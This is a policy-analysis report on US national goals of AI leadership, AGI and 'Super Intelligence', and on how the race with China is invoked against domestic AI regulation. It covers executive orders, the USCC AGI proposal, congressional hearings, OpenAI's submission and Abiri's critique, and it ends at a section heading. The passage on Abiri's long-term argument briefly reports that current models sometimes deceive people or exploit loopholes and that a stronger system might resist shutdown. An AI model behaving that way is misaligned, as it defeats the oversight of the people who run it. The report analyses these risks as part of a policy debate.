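# AGI and AI leadership as US national goals, and their effect on domestic AI regulation

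## What the United States has declared it wants from AI

Since 2019, presidents of both parties have declared that the United States should lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Donald Trump made this policy in his first term. Joe Biden kept the aim and tied it to safety, and Trump restated it as "global AI dominance" after returning to office in 2025. In September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on a website whose menu listed "Lead the World in AI" first among the administration's top priorities, before the economy and national security.

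The declarations affect domestic law because officials cite them when deciding whether AI developers should face binding rules. How strongly they can support such a decision depends on exactly what the country has said it wants, which the documents define more loosely than the slogans suggest. "Leadership" has meant better research, better models, more foreign customers and more influence over technical standards. In November 2024 a federal commission went further and asked Congress to fund a race to artificial general intelligence.

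### AGI, superintelligence and ordinary AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The word "general" distinguishes it from systems that do one job, such as recognising faces or playing Go. More precise definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others require human-level performance at every mental task, including those nobody pays for. Two informed people can therefore disagree about whether the same model is AGI, which is a problem for a country that wants to reach AGI first.

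Superintelligence is usually a stronger term, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Guy Zidkia, a technology executive, who calls it intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field".

Federal law uses a far broader definition. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces the statutory text, which defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That includes everything from a spam filter to the most capable model in the world. When a president adopts this definition and orders the government to pursue leadership in AI, the order covers all of these systems.

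### Three goals under one name

Officials use "leadership" for at least three goals, and it helps to give each a name.

The AGI goal is to be the first country to build AGI. It would have a clear end point if people agreed on how to define AGI. As a national objective, it also assumes that the first country to build AGI gains an advantage that a country building it a year later cannot take away.

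The capability goal is to have the most capable models at any given time. The usual measure is the lead, the number of months by which the best American systems are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The goal has no end point, so a country can gain or lose the lead repeatedly.

The adoption goal is for businesses and governments around the world to use American chips, models and software, and to follow technical standards that Americans had a large part in writing. Market share measures success at this better than any test of a model's abilities.

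A country can lead in AI capability and still lose users to a rival whose models are good enough and cheaper. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of November 2026, found that Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) are already widely used across the American economy. They are in demand because of their low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier, and the committee saw no American open-weight model that could compete at that price. The chairmen compared the situation with that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned against their equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked.

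The goals can also require opposite policies. A government that cared only about being first to AGI might build it in secret and sell it to nobody, while one that cared about adoption would want American models to be cheap and widely available. The conflict is clearest with advanced chips, because selling them abroad spreads American technology but also gives foreign developers the means to train rival models. When an official says that a measure would help or harm "American leadership," the meaning therefore depends on which goal the official has in mind.

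### What a president can order, and what takes Congress

Most of the declarations are executive orders. *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Sehgal, 2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislature, describes an executive order as an instruction from the president to agencies and officials of the executive branch. A president may write anything into one, but it is not a statute, and it survives a court challenge only if it is a constitutional use of the president's authority. A later president can revoke it unilaterally, and most presidents revoke some of their predecessor's orders. Congress can pass a law that contradicts it, but the president would have to sign that law or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto.

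An executive order also cannot raise money. Trump's first AI order of his second term ends with the usual limits (Federal Register, 2025). Officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning the money Congress votes, and nobody can enforce it against the government in court. Orders mostly cannot bind private companies either, because a president normally needs authority from an existing statute to impose a duty on an AI developer.

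The other instruments in this history differ in legal force. A national security memorandum works much like an executive order but is directed mainly at the defence and intelligence agencies. An action plan sets out what an administration intends to do, and it binds no company or state until an agency or Congress acts on it. An advisory commission's recommendations are not binding.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, and federal statutes override state laws that conflict with them. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law too, when they make rules under powers that Congress gave them. An executive order that merely declares state laws unwelcome does not override them, so Trump acted indirectly in December 2025. After some Republican legislators had failed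 to attach a moratorium on state AI regulation to must-pass bills, he directed the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to use their existing powers against state laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

### Leadership under Trump and Biden, 2019 to 2024

Trump signed the earliest of the orders, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 11 February 2019. Its policy clause committed the government to "sustain and enhance the scientific, technological, and economic leadership position" of the country in AI research, development and deployment. The order combined the capability goal with part of the adoption goal, since Trump also wanted the United States to drive the development of technical standards and to open foreign markets to American AI companies.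 It did not mention AGI. Three days later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model notable mainly for being able to write a coherent paragraph or two.

Biden's order of October 2023, issued after ChatGPT's release, set out eight principles for the government's work on AI. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure". The second presents leadership as a result of good policy, with responsible innovation, competition and collaboration that "will allow the United States to lead in AI". Biden added that leadership includes pioneering the safeguards for deploying a technology and promoting them abroad, as well as making technological advances. In this report's terms, the order combines the capability goal with a version of the adoption goal that involves spreading safety practices as well as a product.

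A year later, Biden stated the capability goal more directly in the national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. Its first objective was that the United States must "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". To that end, the memorandum addressed the inputs to frontier development, such as skilled immigrants, chips, electric power and protection against espionage. Its next objectives concerned military and intelligence use of AI, and then international governance. Biden set no target date for any level of AI and did not make AGI an objective. Because the first objective included safety, an unsafe American system would not have met it, even if it was ahead of every rival.

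In its last week, the Biden administration shifted its emphasis a little further towards the inputs to AI. Announcing an order on data centres and power supply on 14 January 2025, Vice President Harris (2025) said it was "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI" and spoke of maintaining the country's competitive advantage. Trump's order on AI leadership followed nine days later, and its sentences about leadership are so similar to hers that it could be hard to tell which party wrote which.

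### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The call to race for AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Congress created it in October 2000 to report each year on the national security implications of trade with China and to recommend legislation, according to the Commission's description accompanying its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). It has no power to make or fund policy. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), Cleveland noted that the commissioners had unanimously approved that year's report, with 32 recommendations, and took this as a sign of bipartisan consensus on China.

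The first recommendation in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The commissioners defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans "across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two parts of this definition set different standards. A system that only equals people in every domain meets the first but not the second, which comes close to Zidkia's description of superintelligence. On the stricter reading, the commissioners were proposing a race to superintelligence, although they called it AGI.

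The recommendation came with two measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would fund those contracts. It would also direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX" rating to items that the AI industry needs. DX is the higher of two priority grades under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A supplier who accepts a DX-rated order must fill it before lower-rated and ordinary commercial orders, so a DX rating for chips or transformers would have given the project's orders priority. The recommendation contains no safety condition and does not specify who would own or control the result.

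Two of the commissioners explained the proposal to Axios (2025) the following February. Michael Kuiken, who had suggested it to the others, said that the government would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the design to the executive branch. He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. They did, but the Army directed the Manhattan Project and the government owned the bomb. Kuiken also said he wanted "the United States government with this capability", but contracts with private companies would not give the government that capability unless their terms required it.

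The reason for hurrying was first-mover advantage. Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. Kuiken also argued that the country should expect to be surprised by how advanced China was, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. This is a defensible rule for planning under uncertainty, but it is not evidence that China was in the race. On the day the recommendation came out, a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry complained in The Obsolete Newsletter that it rested on "threadbare evidence".

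Axios also asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said that most people would rather see the American government have the capability than the Chinese one. This answer addressed which country would have AGI but not whether anyone could control it. The other commissioner, Randall Schriver, said the new administration wanted to unleash the companies, but he did not think it was "completely allergic to regulations" in such a field. He was more concerned about complacency while China surged ahead. Neither commissioner told Axios that a race to AGI required the government to leave developers unregulated.

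There is no public sign that Congress has funded the programme. This would not be unusual, since Congress and the executive often do not act on the Commission's advice, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Commission also no longer seems to be promoting the programme, at least in public. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has no AGI programme among its published items. It recommends tighter control of advanced chips, including renting access to them through the cloud instead of selling them; a task force on robots and other autonomous systems; and a "Quantum First" national goal with a 2030 deadline. One item, on advanced technology competition with China, refers readers to a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out that the annex includes the AGI proposal.

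For the quantum proposal, the commissioners explained how being first would give a country an advantage. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that global systems now depend on, so the first country to have one could read what others believed to be secret. The 2024 AGI recommendation has no similarly specific explanation of how a country would benefit from reaching AGI first.

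By August 2026 Kuiken, now the Commission's vice chairman, had shifted his priority to a national data strategy. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 citing Reuters, reported that he considered it the Commission's most important recommendation. The worry was that American developers had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting industrial data that web crawlers cannot reach. The technology chapters of the Commission's November 2026 report cover data and China's effort to control every layer of AI production, from silicon wafers to model weights.

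In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Energy Department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and use AI to speed up research. The mission treats AI as a tool for scientists, and it would succeed if it produced better materials or medicines without producing AGI.

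### From leadership to dominance

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025 to clear away Biden-era policies. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of a competitive economy, national security and "human flourishing". It repeats "sustain and enhance" from Trump's 2019 order but replaces that order's "leadership position" with "dominance". Dominance suggests a margin that rivals cannot easily close, while a country could hold a leadership position with a lead of only a few weeks. Trump did not say how to measure whether the country had achieved dominance.

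The order is short and mentions neither China nor AGI. Trump used the statutory definition of "AI", which covers spam filters. He also did not choose between the capability goal and the adoption goal, leaving that to an action plan due within 180 days.

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI and states what will decide it: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap the economic and military benefits. An ecosystem is large when many people build on it, so the plan leans towards the goal of adoption, even though much of it deals with the research, data centres and power supply needed for the goal of capability. It does not name AGI as the goal of the race. On the day the plan was published, Trump also signed an order on AI exports, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of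 the American AI Technology Stack*. In it he separated the two goals more clearly than in any other document in the series: the country must lead in developing frontier capabilities, and must also ensure that the world adopts American technologies, standards and governance models.

Later orders repeat the language of dominance without making it more precise. Introducing the Genesis Mission, Trump wrote that "America is in a race for global technology dominance" in the development of AI (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*). The December 2025 order on state laws treats AI leadership as a means of promoting national and economic security and "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A June 2026 order refers to cybersecurity that enhances "both our national security and our global AI dominance" (Federal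 Register, 2026). It also makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and to cultivate the country's advanced AI-enabled capabilities, which restates the capability goal with more attention to keeping what the country has. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), returns to the milder wording that the United States should remain "the global leader in AI innovation".

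### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, after a summit with technology executives, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives the order's number as 14434 and notes that it applies to documents other than statutes.

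This is a change of name, although the usual meaning of superintelligence could suggest that the United States is now pursuing superhuman AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, advised companies that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, but a definition in statute would still need an act of Congress. In remarks that Giella reported in December 2026, Trump explained the change as a matter of accuracy: "It's not artificial, it's super." Some agencies kept writing "AI" even though Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy".

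The change in terminology makes federal documents from October 2026 onwards easy to misread. American leadership in Super Intelligence is the same goal that American leadership in AI was in August, and it covers the same chatbots and fraud detectors. A reference to it is not evidence of a decision to build AI that surpasses people. Company executives still use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Giella cites Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who warned that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. His warning would make little sense if superintelligence meant the software that agencies already use.

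### Who has made AGI the goal

None of the orders, memoranda and plans described above makes AGI the national objective. Acts of Congress come closer, but they do not set that goal either. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto, lists two relevant purposes of federal AI policy: continued US leadership in AI research and development, and leading the world in the development and use of "trustworthy" AI systems. These purposes have a firmer legal footing than any of the executive orders because no president can revoke them. They cover the capability goal and part of the adoption goal, with the qualification that the systems be trustworthy.

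In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's tasks include studying how AGI might come about and preparing policy on its adoption and risks. Congress wanted the Pentagon to be ready for AGI, but did not tell it to build AGI first. That would need a programme and a budget, roughly what the Commission had asked for in 2024.

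On the public record, the goal of being first to AGI comes from the Commission, from individual officials and advisers, and from the companies. OpenAI has had AGI in its charter since 2018, and Meta named its AI division after superintelligence in 2025. Kuiken argued that because everyone was headed toward AGI, the country ought to get there first. Classified documents may go further, and officials are free to say in speeches what they have not put into orders. But an official who opposes a rule because it might make the United States lose the race to AGI is appealing to a goal that no public law or order has set, and that some of the companies subject to the rule helped to create.

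## How the leadership goal becomes an argument against regulation

A country can want to lead the world in AI and still regulate it heavily. To get from the goal to a conclusion about rules, officials need an argument, and they usually compress it. Speaking to reporters in September 2026, Trump got it down to "whoever wins AI wins", as *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reported. Written out, the argument has five premises:

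1. Being ahead in AI is decisive. The leading country gains an economic and military advantage that the runner-up cannot recover.
2. The American lead is small.
3. Rules slow American developers down.
4. China will not slow down to match.
5. Losing would be worse than the harms that the rules would prevent.

So the government should impose few rules on AI developers.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If being ahead were not decisive, a rule that delayed American developers would lose them some sales, which a government could weigh like any other cost to business. If the lead were five years, a three-month delay would leave the United States comfortably ahead. If a rule caused no delay, the government would not have to trade speed against safety. If China slowed by as much as the United States did, the gap would stay the same. Finally, if a government thought the harms of unregulated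 AI were as bad as losing, it would have no reason to accept those harms to avoid losing.

One rule rarely decides a race, so the strength of the race argument against a rule depends on how far the rule shifts the odds. The usual comparison between the harm of losing and the harms from AI leaves this out. If a rule raises the probability of losing by Δp, losing would do harm L, and the rule reduces the expected harm from AI by H, then the race is a reason to reject the rule only when Δp × L is greater than H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100 and a rule raises the chance of losing by one percentage point. The rule then adds 1 to the expected harm from losing. If it also removes a 5 per cent chance of an accident with a harm of 40, it prevents 2 in expected harm and is worth having, even though losing the race would be two and a half times as bad as the accident. Anyone who uses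 the argument therefore has to make it rule by rule, because there is no single Δp for regulation in general.

The claims that the lead is fragile and that it is decisive are also in tension. If one rule could erase the lead, a rival could presumably close it in other ways too, so it is hard to see why holding it today decides anything. The usual answer is to assume that reaching AGI first would settle the competition. If the first country to build AGI could use it to speed up its own research or disable its rivals' systems, a lead of a few months might give it a permanent advantage. The argument is therefore strongest for the AGI goal, which no public law or order sets, and weaker for the capability goal, which has no endpoint.

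### The argument in Congress

In May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, used the goal of AI leadership to argue against regulation. He called a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" to examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

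After the hearing, Cruz told Fox News Digital that "the winner will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily" and that losing would be "catastrophic" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). On another occasion, he also said that the winning nation's values would be built into AI and that a Chinese victory would make AI a tool of global surveillance (Senate Commerce Committee, *We Must Do Both*). He relied on the hearing's witnesses for the size of the US lead. Altman told him it was hard to measure but was "not a huge amount of time", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

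IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* describes Cruz's opening statement, in which he blamed Biden's 2023 order for laying the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications. He said these had inspired state bills that threatened startups with "heavy compliance costs". In these statements Cruz weighed the catastrophe of losing against the cost of compliance, but not against whatever the audits might have caught, which is the comparison his argument requires.

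People who invoke AI leadership to oppose regulation often leave out the premise that China will not slow down, perhaps because it seems obvious. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, did state it in January 2025, when he wrote that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). He dismissed the question too quickly, since by then China had required security assessments of public generative AI services for well over a year.

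The executives mostly agreed with Cruz. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that they urged a hands-off approach, a marked shift for Altman, who in 2023 had suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models. He now said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to a summary that the blogger thezvi quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Altman was willing to accept "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Taken literally, this condition rules out any regulation that causes delay, however much harm it would prevent.

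House leaders have made shorter versions of this argument. Speaker Mike Johnson promised to "regulate only where we must" and warned that the window for American leadership would not stay open indefinitely, according to his office. Representative Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, published *Trump sees the China threat* in the Washington Examiner in July 2026. The article builds on Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes" to lead, and urges Congress to remove barriers instead of "placing new obstacles in front of American innovators".

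Babin's article shows how much the argument can leave out. He names no rule that has slowed anyone and no harm that a rule might prevent. He writes that the United States has "every advantage" and received roughly three-quarters of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, adding only that leadership is never guaranteed. A reader who accepted all of this could still think the country has room for some regulation. Much of the article is about what government should do. Babin's own bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data for AI training. His committee had also approved a bipartisan package of ten AI bills, which included measures on security, workforce training and accountability.

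### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI used the race with China to argue for specific legal changes. In March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, answered the White House's call for proposals for its AI action plan with a fifteen-page submission. He wrote that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He listed four strategic advantages for China: its ability as an authoritarian state to marshal resources, its infrastructure deals abroad, American state laws, and American copyright law.

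Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures that year. He proposed that companies could choose to work with a federal office, perhaps a remodelled version of the government's AI Safety Institute, which would test models and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models that the governor had already vetoed. He conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

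Lehane supported this request by arguing that each new state law would slow companies in America but not those in China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against companies in America. The asymmetry is real, but how much it matters depends on how much the laws slow companies down. The bargain also leaves the safety work optional, since a company could refuse to have the government test its models if it gave up the protection that came with the scheme.

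OpenAI relied on the same asymmetry between American and Chinese developers in its copyright request, but claimed higher stakes. It asked the government to defend the view that training a model on copyrighted works is fair use, the doctrine that lets people use such works without permission for some purposes. Lehane expected Chinese developers to have "unfettered access" to the same material whatever American law said. If American companies lacked it, he argued, "the race for AI is effectively over". Restrictions would therefore handicap American laboratories and, he added, do little to protect authors.

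The argument depends more on this last step than on the talk of a race. If an author's book ends up in a Chinese model anyway, a rule that keeps it out of American models prevents only part of the harm, so H in the comparison above is smaller. But the author may object less to such a model existing than to an American company earning money from the book without paying, and an American rule can fully address that harm whatever happens in China. Lehane compared free access with no access, but developers can also buy licences. The race would be over only if paying for data put American companies decisively behind, and he did not estimate how much they would have to pay.

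### "AI nationalism" in the oversight hearings

The AI race was already a theme in Congress before Trump's return, when Democrats controlled the Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses testified for about fifteen hours. Leach grouped the witnesses by affiliation and coded the testimony by theme to find the assumptions that witnesses and senators shared.

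She found three: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and what she calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company Deep Media, contrasted a "market-driven" American approach with China's state-directed one and warned senators against copying Chinese rules. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building its political system's values into AI and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens democracy. Leach concludes that this way of talking makes criticism of the companies seem anti-American and narrows what senators consider doing.

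The belief that AI development is inevitable is also relevant, because it generalizes the premise that China will not slow down. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," Dally said, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Leach also quotes Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, who did not expect a pause in AI development even though some experts had called for one.

The study is good evidence that people raised these ideas in the hearings. It is weaker evidence of how common or influential the ideas were, because a single researcher did the coding and gives illustrative quotations without counting how often each theme came up. The text also gives the number of participants as sixteen, ten of them from industry, while the appendix lists twenty-one. Several of the people quoted talked about the race without opposing regulation. Gupta said in the same remarks that "something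 needs to be done". Dally was describing a balance between security, abuse of the technology and the lead. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, but in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing the developers of advanced models.

### Abiri's case that the trade weakens security

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has written the most direct attack on the argument. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up safety oversight now in the belief that the speed they gain will make the country more secure later. He sums up the policy as "win first, tidy up later". He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and that deregulation should be judged by its effect on national security, then asks whether it improves that security.

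As he reconstructs it, the trade rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules cause enough delay for their removal to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away. He rejects the first because American and Chinese models were converging fast up to early 2025, and the second because well-designed rules in other industries have often done little to slow innovation. Most of the paper concerns the third, which he examines over three periods taken from the 2023 Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

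Over the next year or so, Abiri is mainly concerned with disinformation, though he says much of the reasoning also applies to cyberattacks. AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce, while checking them is as hard as before. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. The main proposed remedies are labels that record a file's origin and any changes to it, disclosure of how platforms decide what to show people, and legal liability for harm that a company could have foreseen. Abiri argues that all of these need legal backing, because otherwise nobody from the model's developer to the advertiser faces a penalty for spreading a falsehood. Companies had voluntarily promised such measures but delivered them inconsistently.

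The danger Abiri stresses over one to three years is biological weapons. Most people used to lack the expertise to make them, but models that explain procedures and troubleshoot experiments could weaken that barrier. The countermeasures include testing models before release, giving extra scrutiny to those trained with very large amounts of computing power, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Abiri argues that developers will skip or game such checks if no one enforces them and the market rewards speed. Openly released models add to the danger because nobody can withdraw them once others have copied them. The "mutually assured deregulation" of his title is what happens if each country loosens its standards to keep up with the others, leaving all of them easier to attack.

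His long-term argument is about AGI. Existing models sometimes deceive people or exploit loopholes in their instructions, and a far more capable system with the same faults might be impossible to shut down if it were in charge of military or intelligence operations. A country might not get a second chance, so he thinks safeguards have to be in place before deployment, but a race discourages adding them at that stage.

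Abiri responds to three arguments for racing to build AGI. The first is that democracies must build it before others do so that it reflects their values. He answers that models would soon be stolen or leaked, and that others could strip out the safeguards. The second is that safety researchers need to study the most advanced systems. He says they already have access to frontier models and still cannot fix the faults, and that mandatory testing and staged release would give them more orderly ways to learn. His example is the Asilomar conference of 1975, after which biologists continued research on recombinant DNA under strict containment rules. The third is that an early lead grows over time while safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a country that slows down to work on safety falls behind rivals that benefit from its discoveries. He answers that restraint under the Chemical Weapons Convention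 did not stop defensive research. That addresses a worry about research, but it does not show that a country that slows down would keep its position.

The best response to Abiri uses his own evidence that AI capabilities spread quickly, which reduces the value of restraint as well as the value of a lead. If a Chinese laboratory can match an American model within months and give it away, an American rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of American models delays its spread by only months. Someone planning an attack can use whichever model is least guarded, and domestic law does not reach that model. Abiri's answer is international coordination, but the argument he is attacking includes the premise that China will not take part.

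A short lead may also be worth more than Abiri allows. A country whose models are six months ahead at finding software flaws can repair its own systems before anyone else has the means to attack them. If AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead could also grow. Abiri concedes that the trade might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, so his case depends on showing that it would not. He cannot show this for AGI, because nobody has yet seen AGI used strategically.

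The case for regulation also depends on which rules the country would actually get. Abiri defends well-designed rules but admits that bad ones can be costly, as he thinks the Dodd-Frank banking reforms were for small banks. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, told a House committee that the AI rules states were proposing would decimate small developers and weaken the country's competitiveness and security. He wanted a moratorium to give innovators "breathing space". The R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025) cites the internet as a precedent, arguing that the United States won that contest and should keep the freedom to innovate. One success is thin evidence about what caused it, but Thierer's point about the actual proposals is fair, because legislators vote on particular bills and the average quality of regulation elsewhere is a poor guide to any one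 of them.

These replies most weaken Abiri's near-term case. Most of the remedies he discusses there apply to platforms, and a country could require Facebook to disclose how it ranks posts without delaying a frontier model. Someone who believed in the race could support that rule and still oppose rules for developers. The replies weaken his case least where the danger comes from the leading developer's own system. If an American company loses control of the most advanced model, a six-month lead over a Chinese laboratory does not help. The replies also do little to weaken the case for rules at points that every attacker must pass. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whichever country's model helped to design it.

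### The same goal as a reason to intervene

A rule changes the American lead over China by roughly the delay it causes Chinese developers minus the delay it causes American ones. The argument against regulation depends on the assumption that the Chinese delay is zero. But some rules delay Chinese developers more than American ones, and the goal of leading is a reason to have more of those rules.

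Export controls are the clearest case. They require American companies to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad, such as advanced AI chips, and they reduce those companies' sales. Supporters accept this because they expect Chinese developers to lose more. According to *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June 2026 that the country could stay ahead by keeping its chips from China. He and another congressman described the race as "indefinite" and called for legislation to keep the chips from China. They wanted to win the race by adding a restraint on the AI supply chain, whereas Cruz wanted to remove such restraints.

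OpenAI asked for relief from regulation and for government intervention in the same document. Lehane supported strict controls on advanced chips for China and wanted governments to coordinate bans on Huawei chips. He proposed tax credits, loans and government guarantees to finance domestic data centres. He also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for gas turbines and transformers, much like the DX rating in the U.S.-China Commission's AGI proposal. This would be intrusive for any utility that had to wait longer for a transformer as a result.

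People have also used the leadership goal to justify government testing of AI models. The voluntary federal office Lehane proposed would have compared American models with foreign ones and checked the foreign ones for back doors. Abiri reports that Anthropic, in its own submission, wanted federal agencies to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system". A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power has a strong reason to find out what the systems can do, and it may not want to depend on the developers for that information. The leadership goal does not determine whether the government should make testing compulsory.

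Some who accept the race draw other conclusions from it. At Cruz's hearing Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that the United States must win but stressed collaboration, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, distinguished two races when he testified to the House that June. He wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, and to get its technology to allies quickly. But the race to superintelligence, he said, "cannot be won – only survived", and might need a treaty with China if each side could verify what the other was doing. Beall was as firm as Cruz about beating China, but he disagreed with the argument's premises that superintelligence would leave a winner and that China would not agree to limits.

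### Whose interests the argument serves

Critics often say that the story of a race with China is convenient for technology companies. Abiri argues that the companies amplify fear of China to avoid oversight, and Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied the assumptions that senators then adopted. Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI's list of China's advantages included two legal problems that OpenAI itself faced. On the day of Cruz's hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, declared that "Senator Cruz is right" in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025). The argument also predates the technology it is now used to protect. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance, which Abiri cites, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

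A motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. Altman had reason to tell senators that the lead was small, but people with no stake in OpenAI can check by testing American and Chinese models side by side. The critics have interests too. Publishers stand to earn licence fees if training is not fair use, and chip sellers would gain from weaker export controls, even if strong controls might help the United States in the race. Almost everyone in the debate has an interest, so interests alone cannot show who is right. They are also a poor predictor of what these executives say. In September 2026 Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, although OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic.

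Companies' self-interest matters most when outsiders cannot check their claims, which among the five premises applies mainly to the one about delay. Companies know how long their own tests take and how many people work on compliance, and they gain if legislators overestimate both. A mandate also burdens a company only to the extent that it requires work the company would not have done anyway. After Altman called mandatory vetting "disastrous", thezvi asked whether OpenAI was planning to release models without vetting them. If it was not, senators could have asked how many weeks the requirement would add and requested the schedules.

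## Federal rules for AI developers, from repeal to voluntary review

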